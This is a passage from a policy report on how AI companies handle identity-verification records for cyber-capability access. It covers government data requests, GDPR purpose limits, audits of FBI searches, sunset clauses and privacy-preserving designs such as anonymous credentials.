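| Anthropic, January–June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July–December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's total rose about elevenfold in eighteen months, from 71 to 794. The increase may have had nothing to do with ID checks, because OpenAI's user base grew over the same period and investigators were learning that chatbots keep useful records. Neither company reports how many requests sought verification records.

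The companies turn some requests down or find nothing to give. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data in response to 146 of 224 requests for account details and 62 of 75 requests for content. Anthropic provided data in response to 7 of 20 requests for account details and both requests for content. It also received seven preservation requests covering 29 accounts. Anthropic had reported no requests of any kind in the first half of that year. As of 23 July 2026, it had published no newer figures.

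These counts are incomplete. Anthropic reports national security requests a year late and only as a range, which for 2024 was 0 to 99. The counts also exclude civil lawsuits. OpenAI gave governments content from 84 accounts in the second half of 2025, while the order in the New York Times case alone covered 20 million conversations. The export-control order would not be counted either, because it demanded no data.

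The number of records that authorities could ask for may also be growing. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against account bans in the first half of 2026, and since June it has let some flagged users prove their identity. If one appeal in ten involved an ID check, that would create about 40,000 verification records every six months, probably far more than the cyber programme does.

### The EU and Britain

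European law makes it easier for authorities to obtain a user's identity than content. Since 18 August 2026, an EU regulation on electronic evidence has let authorities in one member state send an order directly to a service provider's representative in another. The provider normally has ten days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency. A prosecutor can approve an order for data that only identifies a user, whatever the criminal offence. An order for content needs a judge's approval and, in most cases, an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The regulation covers online services for which storing users' data is a defining feature, and it isn't yet clear whether every chatbot qualifies.

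EU data protection law limits what companies may do with an ID on their own initiative, but it allows disclosures that EU or member state law requires. A court order from outside the EU, however, does not justify sending personal data abroad unless an international agreement supports it or the transfer has another legal basis. This gives a European user an argument against an American subpoena, but an American company that refuses to comply may face penalties at home.

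An agreement between Britain and the United States, in force since October 2022, lets British authorities investigating serious crime send orders for data directly to American companies. They can't use it to target people in the United States. In such an investigation, British police can therefore obtain a British bug hunter's prompts from an American server and no longer have to ask the US government to get them.

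## Do purpose limits, bans on other uses and audits hold?

Purpose limitation is the main legal rule against a company reusing personal data on its own initiative, rather than under an order from a court or government. Article 5(1)(b) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, requires a company to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and bars it from processing the data further in a way that is incompatible with those purposes.

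The second part allows different uses of data if they are compatible with the original purpose. The Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), issued by the EU's data protection authorities under the law that preceded the GDPR, gives the example of a shop that delivers vegetable boxes. The shop can obviously use a customer's address for each week's delivery. Before passing her details to a butcher, it has to assess whether that use is compatible. Secretly using data about customers' computers to give Windows users bigger discounts than Apple users is very likely incompatible.

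### A passport reused to close an account

Article 6(4) of the GDPR lists five factors that a company must consider before it reuses data. Suppose a security researcher lives in Lisbon and holds a passport from a country where an AI company doesn't sell its models. The company checks her passport and gives her access to its models' cyber capabilities. Six months later, it searches its verification records for passports from such countries and closes the holders' accounts, including hers.

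| Factor | The company's argument | The researcher's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the purposes | Both concern who may use the model | Preventing misuse has little to do with where a company sells |
| Context of the collection | The terms mentioned regional limits | The company said it would only confirm who she was |
| Nature of the data | The search needs only the issuing country | The same record holds her face template |
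| Consequences for her | She loses a commercial service | She loses a tool she works with, although she lives where the company does sell |
| Safeguards | Staff see one field, and she can appeal | Nobody warned her or let her prove where she lives |

The law doesn't say how to weigh the factors. On these facts the reuse is probably incompatible, mainly because of what the company told her and because a passport is poor evidence of where someone lives. The Article 29 Working Party also wants a stricter assessment when people had little choice about handing over their data. The company would have a better case if it warned users first and asked for proof of address before closing an account.

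Anthropic tells organisations applying for cyber access that it considers their legal environment and the risk that someone could compel access. If a company says this at the start, refusing the cyber tier to an applicant in a particular country is part of the original purpose, but closing an ordinary account because of the holder's passport is still a new use.

A company can skip the compatibility test by getting the person's consent to the new use. Article 9 requires explicit consent or another narrow justification for a face template used to identify someone, even if the new use would pass that test.

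### How "safety and compliance" weakens the limit

The result depends heavily on how the company worded its first purpose. Besides its promise only to confirm identity, Anthropic cites "legal and safety obligations" and rules out sharing only for purposes "unrelated to verification and compliance". Wording that broad turns many new uses into old ones:

| Later use | Purpose: "to decide who gets cyber access" | Purpose: "safety and compliance" |
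|---|---|---|
| Stopping a banned user from applying again | Covered | Covered |
| Enforcing regional sales limits | Needs the test | Arguably covered |
| Finding users under 18 | Needs the test | Arguably covered |
| Catching people who copy the model | Needs the test | Arguably covered |
| Reporting a suspicious user to the police | Needs the test | Arguably covered |

The Article 29 Working Party would reject most of the last column. It considers "IT-security purposes" usually too vague without more detail, and warns against using one broad purpose to justify activities only remotely related to it. If a company describes its purpose inconsistently, it can't choose the widest version. Regulators have to work out the real purpose from the facts and what people could reasonably expect, so Anthropic's narrow promise would count in the researcher's favour.

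But the company applies the test first, and usually nobody outside sees the result. The GDPR requires the company to tell people before using their data for a new purpose. If it decides the use falls under "safety and compliance", it has no new purpose to announce, and the researcher may learn of the use only when her account is closed.

A vague purpose with no clear end also gives a company an argument for keeping passport data, because the GDPR lets it keep identifiable data for as long as its purposes require. When the company collects the data, it must state how long it will store them or, if that isn't possible, the criteria it will use to decide. A promise to keep data for as long as reasonably necessary adds little to what the law already requires.

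### What legislatures can exempt

EU or national law can authorise an incompatible use if the measure is necessary and proportionate in a democratic society and protects one of the aims listed in Article 23 of the GDPR. The list is long and includes national security, criminal investigations, taxation, public health, social security and the enforcement of civil claims. Much of the expansion in the older identity registers could fall under one of these aims. The GDPR therefore pushes governments to expand a register through legislation, as the EU did with Eurodac, but doesn't prevent the expansion.

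Companies also have some room to use identity data for other purposes. The GDPR's explanatory notes, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, treat reporting a possible crime to the authorities as a company's legitimate interest, unless a binding duty of secrecy forbids it. The GDPR also treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies proper safeguards, and under the notes, research includes privately funded work and technological development. A company that studied how verified users misuse its models could try to rely on the research provision.

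The research exemption may become clearer, as a draft from the Council of the European Union (2026) would confirm that research uses don't need the Article 6(4) test. The draft is part of a package of changes to EU digital law. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported in May that legislators still disagreed about the GDPR changes.

Britain has gone further. Article 8A of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which Parliament added in 2025, lists new uses that automatically count as compatible. A minister can add to the list by regulations, which need Parliament's approval but not a new Act. If people gave their data by consent, however, a company normally needs fresh consent to reuse them, except for some listed or legally authorised uses where it can't reasonably be expected to ask. This could matter to Anthropic's British users, because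 the company relies partly on consent for biometric checks.

### American law and the Twitter case

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR. The Privacy Act of 1974 binds federal agencies, not companies. An agency that keeps records it can look up by a person's name must publish what it uses them for, and generally can't disclose them without consent. A large exception allows disclosure for a "routine use", which the agency must announce in advance and which must be compatible with the purpose it collected the records for. The Act could cover an agency's own file on someone who applies for Anthropic's most powerful cyber tier, since the US government helps review those applications. It wouldn't cover Anthropic's copy, and it protects only citizens and permanent residents.

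Companies mainly face laws against deceiving consumers. In the best-known case about reused security data, Twitter began asking users in 2013 for a phone number or email address to protect their accounts, for example by sending a code when they logged in. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), more than 140 million people provided these details between 2014 and 2019. Twitter didn't tell them that it also let advertisers match the details against their own lists to choose who saw an advert.

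According to Willkie's *Twitter reaches $150 million settlement with DOJ and FTC* (2022), the misleading statements ended in September 2019 and the settlement was announced on 25 May 2022. The settlement therefore came two years and eight months after the practice ended, and about nine years after it began. Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, or about $1.07 per affected user. It also had to tell users what it had done, stop profiting from the data, limit employees' access to personal data and offer a way to secure an account without a phone number.

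Even this penalty depended on a 2011 order that barred Twitter from misrepresenting how it protected users' data. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so a company under no such order might have escaped a fine.

Deception law holds a company to what it said, so the most specific promises are the easiest to enforce. If Anthropic used passports for advertising, its promise to use them only to confirm identity would be strong evidence against it. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to use them only for "safety, compliance and business purposes". People also have some protection if a company later changes its policy, because the FTC has long argued that a company needs their clear agreement before it applies a materially different policy to data it already holds.

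Some states add rules on biometric data. Illinois requires a company to state why it is collecting a scan of someone's face geometry and how long it will keep the scan, and to get written permission before collecting it. The company must destroy the scan once it has achieved the initial purpose, or within three years of the person's last interaction with the company, whichever comes first. People can sue for $1,000 or more themselves, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle one such case. Texas and Washington have similar laws, but only the state can enforce them.

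The Illinois deadline probably explains the three-year limit in Persona's consent text. The law sets three years as the maximum, and a company that needs a face scan only to compare it with a passport should delete it much sooner. Here again, a broader purpose lets a company keep the data longer. The Illinois law also excludes photographs, so it protects the face template but not the passport image.

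### Australia's ban on other uses

A law can also list the permitted uses and make every other use a crime. Australia did this for COVIDSafe, its contact-tracing app. The health minister issued temporary rules two days before the app launched on 27 April 2020. According to a summary by the Parliament of Australia, these rules limited data storage on a phone to 21 days and banned coercing anyone into using the app. Parliament replaced them in mid-May with the *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020*.

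Sprintlaw's legal guide, *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020*, lists offences that include collecting, using or disclosing COVIDSafe data without permission, decrypting data on a phone and storing uploaded data abroad. Offenders faced up to five years in prison. Mondaq's *COVIDSafe legislative framework* notes that nobody could use the data to enforce laws unrelated to contact tracing. The Act also overrode any other Australian law that would have permitted what it banned. Singapore had no such provision when police obtained TraceTogether data under an older power.

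The Act required officials to delete the central database once the minister declared that the country no longer needed the app. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner's *COVIDSafe Assessment 5* (2022) found that the health department deleted the data and all backups on 30 September 2022, 45 days after the end date. The department kept aggregate statistics, as the archives law required. Its one failure, a minor one, was that it didn't do enough to tell users that the app could no longer collect data.

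The privacy commissioner's *COVIDSafe Report May–November 2022* (Falk, 2022) lists 20 medium and 23 low privacy risks that inspections found in how state and territory health authorities handled COVIDSafe data. The three authorities that had used the national database had copied data from it into their own paper or electronic records. Some authorities either hadn't assessed the privacy risks or had ignored the recommendations from their assessments. In the final six months, the commissioner received no complaints or reports of breaches.

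Intelligence agencies collected some COVIDSafe data. According to iTnews' *COVIDSafe data 'incidentally' collected by intelligence agencies in first six months*, this could happen when they carried out warrants for other information. The Act allowed such incidental collection if the agency then deleted the data. The inspector-general who oversees the agencies found no evidence, then or in the final report, that any of them had decrypted or used it.

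The Australian ban therefore seems to have held, but police had little to gain from breaking it. The OAIC notes that no user who tested positive uploaded any data between mid-November 2021 and mid-May 2022, so the database contained almost no recent contacts. In Singapore, by contrast, the data covered most of the population. Still, the Australian law gave officials no legal way to use the data for other purposes, and it provided for an inspector who would probably have noticed a breach.

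### What an auditor has to see

To detect misuse in an AI access programme, an auditor would need a log of who opened each identity record, when and why, not just the company's policies. She would also need a log of searches, because someone could look up every passport from one country without opening an individual file. A list of disclosures should show what was sent to whom and on what legal authority. To confirm deletions, she has to check the backups, as the Australian inspectors did, and the vendor's copies. Copies that spread can be hard to trace, as when ICE failed to find every version of its Medicaid file.

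The auditor should also see when staff link a person's name to their prompts. PPC Land reports that Anthropic separates flagged content from the user's ID but can reverse this to enforce its terms. The log should record each reversal and the reason for it.

An auditor can check most of this using record numbers in place of names, and open a few files to confirm that the log is accurate. She doesn't need to browse passports, which would give more people access to the identity data.

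The GDPR already requires some of these records. A company must record its purposes, the kinds of recipients and, where possible, its deletion deadlines, and show this record to a regulator on request. It must also have the right to audit a vendor such as Persona. But the company chooses the auditor, and nobody has to publish the findings.

### Audits of the FBI's searches

The best evidence on what audits of searches can achieve comes from US surveillance under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate warrant for each target. The agencies also collect messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. The FBI can search its share of the data by an American's name or email address. During the period of the worst abuses, the rules required a search to be reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence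 or evidence of a crime.

Justice Department lawyers audit samples of these searches and report violations to a special court. In October 2018 the court ruled that the FBI's safeguards were inadequate. FBI staff had searched for large groups of people without good reason, in one case using more than 70,000 identifiers of people with access to FBI buildings and systems. The FBI also hadn't kept separate records of its searches for Americans, which made audits harder. After losing an appeal in 2019, the FBI agreed to keep such records and write down reasons for viewing the results.

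The misuse continued. Auditors later found that in June 2020 someone at the FBI had searched for 133 people arrested during the protests over the murder of George Floyd. Another search covered more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The Justice Department judged that only eight of the identifiers were linked closely enough to foreign influence to justify a search. The court described these cases in an April 2022 opinion and put the number of improper searches up to early 2021 at more than 278,000. The government released a censored version of the opinion in May 2023, almost three years after the June 2020 search.

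The FBI made its most effective changes in 2021 and 2022. Its system had searched Section 702 data by default, so staff could search it by accident. The changes required staff to select the data deliberately and to get a lawyer's approval before searching for 100 or more people at once. Searches for Americans fell from about 3 million in 2021 to about 119,000 in 2022. The reforms don't explain the whole fall, because a single investigation into foreign hacking accounted for roughly 1.9 million searches in 2021. In 2024 Congress required a supervisor or lawyer to approve nearly all searches for Americans.

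The audits worked, but slowly. They uncovered abuses that the people affected could never have discovered, and they gave the court and Congress evidence for demanding changes. But they didn't prevent the searches of 2020, even though the court had identified the same problem two years earlier. Changing the default setting probably did more than another report would have.

### Auditors inside AI companies

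AI companies have begun to admit outside examiners, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced an audit of its identity data. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups specialise in what models can do, how they behave and how they work inside. They could report that a model helps attackers too readily, but they have no obvious reason to check who has opened a user's passport record.

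The White House said on 3 December that six AI companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so it is too early to say whether these audits will cover identity data.

Trail of Bits' review of Persona's source code is the closest thing so far to an audit of how identity-check records are used, but it could not show what people had done with them.

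| Audit | Who chooses the auditor | What the auditor examines | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDSafe | Parliament, which gave the task to the privacy commissioner | Access controls, deletion and backups | The commissioner |
| FBI searches | The government, with reports to a court | Samples of searches and the reasons for them | The government, after removing secrets |
| Vendor audit under the GDPR | The company that hired the vendor | The vendor's compliance with its duties | Nobody has to |
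| Assessors in AI companies | The AI company | Mainly models and their safeguards | The assessors, though the company can redact some details |

The last arrangement could be extended to identity data fairly easily, since the companies have already accepted that outsiders may publish findings they can't veto. It would need people who know databases and privacy law rather than machine learning.

### A model clause

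An AI company could put the following terms in its contract with everyone it verifies:

1. We use your identity records only to decide whether you may use the capability you applied for, and to stop people we have banned from applying again.
2. We do not use them for anything else, even if we consider the new use compatible. This includes sales restrictions, age checks, advertising and model training.
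3. We and our vendors delete your ID image, selfie and face template, with all copies, within seven days of our final decision. We then keep only the result and, if we ban you, a scrambled form of your ID number.
4. We disclose your records only when the law compels us, and we tell you unless the law forbids it.
5. Our staff must record a reason before they search identity records or connect your name with your prompts. An outside auditor, whom we cannot dismiss for her findings, checks these entries and our deletions every six months and publishes a report within 90 days.
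6. If we change these terms, the new ones apply to your existing records only if you agree. You keep your access if you refuse.
7. If we break them, we pay you $1,000.

These terms would have protected the researcher in Lisbon. They ban using identity data to enforce a sales restriction, so the company couldn't argue that this use was compatible with the original purpose. After seven days, it would also have no passports to search. It could still ask for proof of address under a separate process, but she would at least know about it.

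The payment addresses the weakness in the Twitter case. At $1,000 each, 140 million users would be owed $140 billion, so no company would accept this term for its whole user base. In a programme with 5,000 verified specialists, a single breach would cost at most $5 million, which a large AI company could afford but would not ignore. To extend the check to millions of people, the company would have to renegotiate the term or accept a much larger liability, and either would draw attention to the expansion.

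With an audit every six months and 90 days to publish, the public would learn of a misuse such as the search for protesters within about nine months instead of three years. But the auditor would still depend on the log, so she might find nothing if an engineer copied the database without leaving an entry. Early deletion would limit what the engineer could take.

The clause gives the least protection against governments. A contract can't override a subpoena, and a preservation request that arrives on the sixth day would still cover the passport image. After that, an investigator could get the result of the check, the name on the account and any prompts the company had kept. To block access to these records, a legislature would have to cancel the older powers that apply to the data, as Australia did for COVIDSafe.

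## Do sunset clauses end such systems or only renew them?

Officials deleted COVIDSafe's data after a minister declared that Australia no longer needed the app. Without that declaration, the database could have stayed. A sunset clause, by contrast, ends a power or programme on a set date unless somebody acts to keep it.

A sunset clause moves the burden of action from the people who want to end a power to the people who want to keep it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bill needs 51 votes in a legislature of 100. Forty members want to keep a surveillance power, 35 want to end it, and 25 won't vote on the subject. These same members would leave a permanent law in place, because only 35 would vote to repeal it, but would let a law with a sunset clause expire, because only 40 would vote to renew it.

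Legislators used sunset clauses long before the term existed. Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* cites the US Sedition Act of 1798, which made some criticism of the government a crime and expired on 3 March 1801. According to *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses*, the campaign group Common Cause proposed the term after the Watergate scandal, hoping to make legislators evaluate government agencies regularly.

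Security laws often pass in a hurry after an attack. Jessie Blackbourn's *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws* (PSA Parliaments, 2016) explains that an expiry date gives legislators a second debate after the crisis, when they know how the powers have worked. *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that the prospect of this debate does harm, because worried legislators accept a law they would otherwise have resisted, expecting to correct it later, and then don't. *Sunset Clauses in Australian Anti-Terror Laws* (McGarrity, Gulati and Williams, 2013) reports a similar complaint, that the clause is the "spoonful of sugar" that helps bad legislation through Parliament.

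### The USA PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and set sixteen of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In March 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent and set a new expiry date for the other two and for a related provision from 2004. These three provisions let the FBI demand business records, keep a wiretap on a suspect who changed phones, and monitor a suspected foreign terrorist with no known link to a group.

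The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorization of the FISA Amendments Act* notes that renewing expiring surveillance provisions became an annual event from 2009. In 2011 Congress extended the three provisions until 1 June 2015. Throughout this period, the government was using one of them, the business-records provision, to collect the phone records of most Americans. The public learned of this only in 2013, when the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden leaked documents about it. At the 2015 deadline, Congress let the provisions lapse briefly, then renewed them with a ban on that bulk collection. Critics had the same leverage at every earlier deadline, but the public didn't yet know about the collection.

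The three provisions lapsed on 15 March 2020, when only the House had passed a renewal. The Senate passed a different version in May, President Trump threatened a veto, and the two chambers never agreed on a final text. The lapse changed less than it might have because the National Security Agency had already closed its phone-records programme, and an exception let the FBI keep using the old powers in investigations begun before the deadline.

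Fourteen of the sixteen provisions became permanent, which is good evidence for Berman's claim that sunsets fail to correct a law, but weaker evidence that they help such laws pass. The Senate approved the PATRIOT Act by 98 votes to 1, so it would probably have passed without any expiry dates.

### Section 702 from 2008 to 2026

Section 702, the law behind the FBI searches that auditors criticised, has had a sunset clause since Congress enacted it in 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) notes that every renewal set a new expiry date, and that Congress has generally changed the law only when renewing it. The table leaves out two stopgap extensions, which moved the December 2017 deadline by a few weeks and the December 2023 deadline by a few months.

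| Renewal | New expiry date | Widened | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | End of 2017 | Nothing | Nothing |
| January 2018 | End of 2023 | No major change | FBI needs a court order for some criminal searches; agencies must notify Congress before resuming "about" collection |
| April 2024 | 20 April 2026 | Drug trafficking as a subject; more kinds of company; vetting of foreign travellers | "About" collection banned; prior approval for most FBI searches for Americans |
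| 18 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 30 April 2026 | 12 June 2026 | Nothing | Nothing |

"About" collection means gathering messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from that target. The National Security Agency announced in 2017 that it was ending this practice, before Congress restricted it (Liu, 2023, *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*).

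*Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation* (Lauenroth, 2025) presents these renewals as evidence that expiry dates improve deliberation. The renewals did produce some limits, but the court-order rule of 2018 is a poor example. Goitein (2026), of the Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, told Congress that the FBI never complied with the rule in six years. In 2024 Congress replaced it with a ban, subject to some exceptions, on FBI searches meant only to find evidence of crime. Congress also set one of the new safeguards, a duty to audit every FBI search for information about an American, to end after two years or once the attorney general certified that the FBI had its own process, so the audits could stop while the searches continued.

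By April 2026 supporters could no longer put together a majority for a long renewal. The House passed a three-year extension with an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency, and the Senate rejected it (Schmad, 2026, *Trump signs stopgap FISA extension after Senate blocks long-term renewal*). Congress passed two short extensions. The first lasted ten days (CBS News, *Trump signs short-term FISA extension*). The second lasted six weeks and passed the House by 261 votes to 111 (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers*). On 11 June a further extension failed by 198 votes to 218, with 19 conservatives joining 199 Democrats against it (McKinnon, 2026, *Spy Power Extension Fails as Conservatives Demand Privacy Reforms*). That bill would have moved the deadline by only 20 days, according to its text in the Congressional Record. Section 702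 lapsed on 12 June.

Reporters gave different reasons for the failure. McKinnon blames the dispute over searching Americans' messages without a warrant. The Washington Examiner's *Congress misses deadline to pass extension of key spy program* (2026) says talks collapsed over Trump's choice of a housing official for a senior intelligence post. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames Trump's attempt to tie the renewal to a voting bill. All three may have contributed, but only the warrant dispute concerns the merits of the surveillance power.

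The surveillance did not stop when the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that orders already in force continue until they expire, and in March a court had approved a year of collection, so the government can use the lapsed power until 17 March 2027. Companies can't simply refuse to help. The Brennan Center points out that when Yahoo refused after an earlier law expired in 2008, the surveillance court ordered it to comply.

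Supporters hope to revive Section 702 before the new Congress meets. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, describes a plan to attach its revival to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the power, warned that waiting until 2027 would produce "a very different 702". *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reports that more than 25 civil society groups objected that the plan would bypass proper debate. On 18 November negotiators had still not decided whether to include it.

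### Britain's replacement for an expiring law

In April 2014 the EU's highest court struck down the directive that required phone and internet companies to keep records of their customers' communications. That July, the British government rushed the Data Retention and Investigatory Powers Act through Parliament in four days so that companies would continue to keep these records. Parliament set the Act to expire on 31 December 2016 and ordered an independent review of surveillance law in the meantime.

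The Act expired on schedule, but Parliament had already passed the broader Investigatory Powers Act in November 2016. The new law also let ministers require companies to keep "internet connection records", which show the online services a device has contacted, for up to a year. It added a safeguard by requiring a judicial commissioner to approve a minister's retention order. The new law has no general sunset clause, so the expanded retention power does not expire automatically.

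On the six-part scale, this was an expansion in the data collected, although a count of expired laws would record it as a success for the sunset clause. Parliament made the change openly, after reviews and a long debate, whereas the 2014 Act had received almost no review or debate. The clause arguably did its job of forcing a proper decision, even though that decision went against privacy.

Other British renewals got far less attention. According to Blackbourn, a Commons committee spent 32 minutes in October 2016 considering whether to extend powers to restrict the movements of terrorism suspects. The government had published figures on the use of these powers only an hour and a half earlier, and opposition members seemed not to have seen the figures. Thirteen MPs attended the first renewal debate on an earlier version of the powers.

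### What separated renewal from lapse

Canada is a rare case where legislators voted down a security power at its deadline. In 2007 the House of Commons refused, by 159 votes to 124, to renew powers of preventive arrest and compulsory questioning that it had approved after the September 2001 attacks. The police had hardly used the powers, and Parliament brought them back in 2013.

The American lapses in 2020 and 2026 came about differently. Majorities in Congress probably wanted some version of the powers, but they couldn't agree on which version, or the president disrupted the deal. Under a sunset clause, a power can lapse because its supporters disagree, just as it can when it has lost their support.

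Renewal was easiest when the agencies used the power constantly and its supporters could put the extension into a bill that had to pass. In December 2017, for example, Congress put a short-term extension of Section 702 into a bill to keep the government funded (Lawfare, *Congress Buys Itself Another Three Weeks on Section 702*). A legislator who wanted the surveillance to end had to vote against funding the government, which in effect moved the burden of action back to opponents.

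Some critics of a power also prefer not to let it expire. Senator Ron Wyden, a leading critic of Section 702, accepted the first stopgap of 2026. He said that expiration "makes reform less likely" (Hawaii Tribune-Herald, *Congress punts on surveillance powers after failing to authorize a long-term extension*, 2026). Reformers want a better law, and the approaching deadline makes the other side negotiate.

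### A safeguard lost by accident

A sunset clause can also end a useful programme. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a federal programme that began in 2007, required about 3,200 high-risk chemical sites to protect materials that terrorists could use. It also let the government check people with access to those sites against its terrorist watchlist. Congress never made the programme permanent, and its authority expired on 28 July 2023.

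The US Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme lapsed in July 2023, although hardly anyone had decided to end it. Three days earlier the House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked a quick vote in the Senate. The government could no longer inspect the sites the programme covered or vet their new staff, and two years later Congress had still not restored it. This vetting resembles the screening AI companies do before giving people access to dangerous capabilities, so advocates of sunset clauses for AI have to accept that such a clause could remove a check while the danger was growing.

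The lapse of Section 702 had a similar side effect, because it repealed the whole of Title VII, including the sections that required a court order before agencies targeted Americans abroad. Six days before the deadline, two senior Republican senators asked the administration to draft, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. Such an order would continue the surveillance with fewer statutory limits than the law it replaced.

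### An end date when nobody votes

No legislature has to vote to renew a private identity check. An AI company that sets an end date for its own check can also move that date, and a manager may need only a minute to do it. Keeping the check is then as easy as if it had no end date. Berman's paradox applies more strongly here, because customers might accept a check more readily if the company calls it temporary.

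The burden returns only if the company needs somebody else's agreement. For existing records, the company could ask each user on the end date whether it may keep her record for another year, and delete the record unless she agrees. For the check itself, an outside reviewer could decide whether to renew it, after the company has published how many people it checked, how many it refused, and how much misuse it found. Britain's 32-minute debate shows why the company should publish these figures weeks before the decision.

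The company also has to say what happens if the reviewer refuses to renew the check. An expired surveillance power stops, but when an identity check ends, the company could open the capability to everyone or close it to everyone. Closing it would cut off the defenders the programme was meant to serve. Opening it by accident could repeat the chemical-site problem, so if the reviewer is late, one automatic 60-day extension would be sensible, though a second would make the deadline meaningless.

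### Deleting each record on its own date

A company can keep the check but delete each person's record after a fixed period. A programme that verifies 1,000 people a month and deletes nothing will hold 60,000 passport images after five years. If it deletes each image after 90 days, it will hold about 3,000 at any time. If it deletes each image after seven days, it will hold about 230.

This is the most dependable of the three triggers. Software can carry it out without a meeting, and there is no single deadline at which the company can claim an emergency. It also makes later uses that need the old images harder. But the check itself can continue indefinitely and spread to more people. A company that makes users verify again every few months would also have a recent image of each of them much of the time.

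### Ending the check when the capability is freely available

The third trigger deals with threshold drift. The case for checking who uses a capability weakens once anyone can download a model that does the same thing, so a company could promise at launch to end the check when such a model becomes available.

Suppose a company starts checking users' identities on 1 April 2026 because its new model can write working exploits. It defines this capability as solving at least 30 of 50 fixed test tasks, and promises to drop the check once two independent evaluators confirm that an open-weight model has reached the same score. The evaluators have 60 days to test a new model, and the company then has 30 days to act. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, as Epoch AI estimated in October, one would reach the score by 1 November, the evaluators would confirm it by 31 December, and the check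 would end by 30 January 2027. If the lag were a year, the check would end by 30 June 2027.

The company can easily avoid the trigger. In October it could release a model that solves 45 tasks, withdraw the old one, and announce that the check protects "advanced exploit development". The open model that solves 30 would then no longer count as comparable. If the company does this every six months, the trigger never fires, and a researcher who needs only the April capability still has to show her passport in 2028. Each announcement might be true, since the newer model would be more dangerous.

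To prevent this, the company would have to freeze the test at launch and leave it with the evaluators. It could still check users of the stronger model, but as a new check with its own published reason and test. It would also have to offer the April capability without a check, for example by keeping the old model available or by relaxing the new one's safeguards for tasks of that difficulty. Relaxing the safeguards is technically harder, because a filter may not be able to tell an easy exploit from a difficult one.

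A check may still stop careless or inexperienced attackers after an open model has caught up, because a hosted model is easier to use than one that needs expensive hardware and some skill to run. The evaluators could allow for this by asking whether an ordinary customer can rent the open model at a similar price. If so, the check mostly burdens people who obey the rules.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google give no end date for their cyber checks on their programme pages, and none promises to drop a check when open models catch up. Only the deletion trigger is partly in use. It covers the IDs in OpenAI's age check and, by default, prompts to Anthropic's Mythos models, but neither company has published a time limit for keeping the passports of its verified security researchers.

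## Can technology verify people without building a reusable register?

Purpose limits, audits and end dates govern records a company already holds. Data minimisation, which the GDPR also requires, applies earlier, when the company should collect only the data it needs. To decide who may use a model that writes exploits, an AI company has to know whether an applicant is qualified and whether it has banned her before. It can find out both without learning her name, though at present it usually asks for her passport.

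The available designs differ mainly in what they leave behind:

| What the company keeps | What it can still do with it later |
|---|---|
| The document, with name, number, birth date and portrait | Search by country or age, compare faces, hand over the passport under a court order |
| Only the result: "passed", the date and the account | Show that it made the check |
| A proof of eligibility and a pseudonym | Recognise the same user and enforce a ban, without knowing who she is |

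### Keeping the document or only the answer

Anthropic's and OpenAI's identity checks begin with a photograph of the whole document. Stored images like these attract thieves. *Age Verification is an AI Cybersecurity Problem* (Kolas, 2026) describes a dark-web service that listed 153 million scans of American and Canadian driving licences. The scans reportedly came from IDScan.net, a company that mainly checks IDs in shops and other physical venues. The company has acknowledged that an intruder may have copied customer information from its cloud.

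If a vendor inspects the passport, tells the AI company only that the person passed, and deletes the image, the company holds much less personal data that could leak. It also can't search its records by nationality, because it never stored that information. OpenAI's age check already works roughly like this.

It is difficult to recognise people who come back without keeping a reusable register. OpenAI lets each individual verify only one account or organisation, and it can't enforce that limit if an identity check returns only a "yes", because that doesn't show whether the person has verified before. The company could keep a hash of the ID number, which is a scrambled version that can't be directly unscrambled. But a nine-digit number has only a billion possible values, so a thief who obtained the hashes could use an ordinary graphics card to hash every value within seconds and find the matches.

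Mixing a secret key into the hash protects the list if it is stolen, provided the key is stored elsewhere, but the company can still test whether any given passport is on the list. A government with names and ID numbers could order the company to run that test. The hash also won't match if a banned user renews her passport or applies with her driving licence instead.

### How an anonymous credential works

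An anonymous credential avoids these problems by letting a person prove a fact without showing the document behind it. Cryptographers proposed the idea in the 1980s. An issuer vouches for the fact, a holder carries the credential, and a verifier checks the proof.

Suppose a professional body certifies penetration testers. Anthropic already accepts certificates such as OSCP and CREST Registered Tester as evidence for some applications, though they show the tester's name. With an anonymous credential, the process would go like this:

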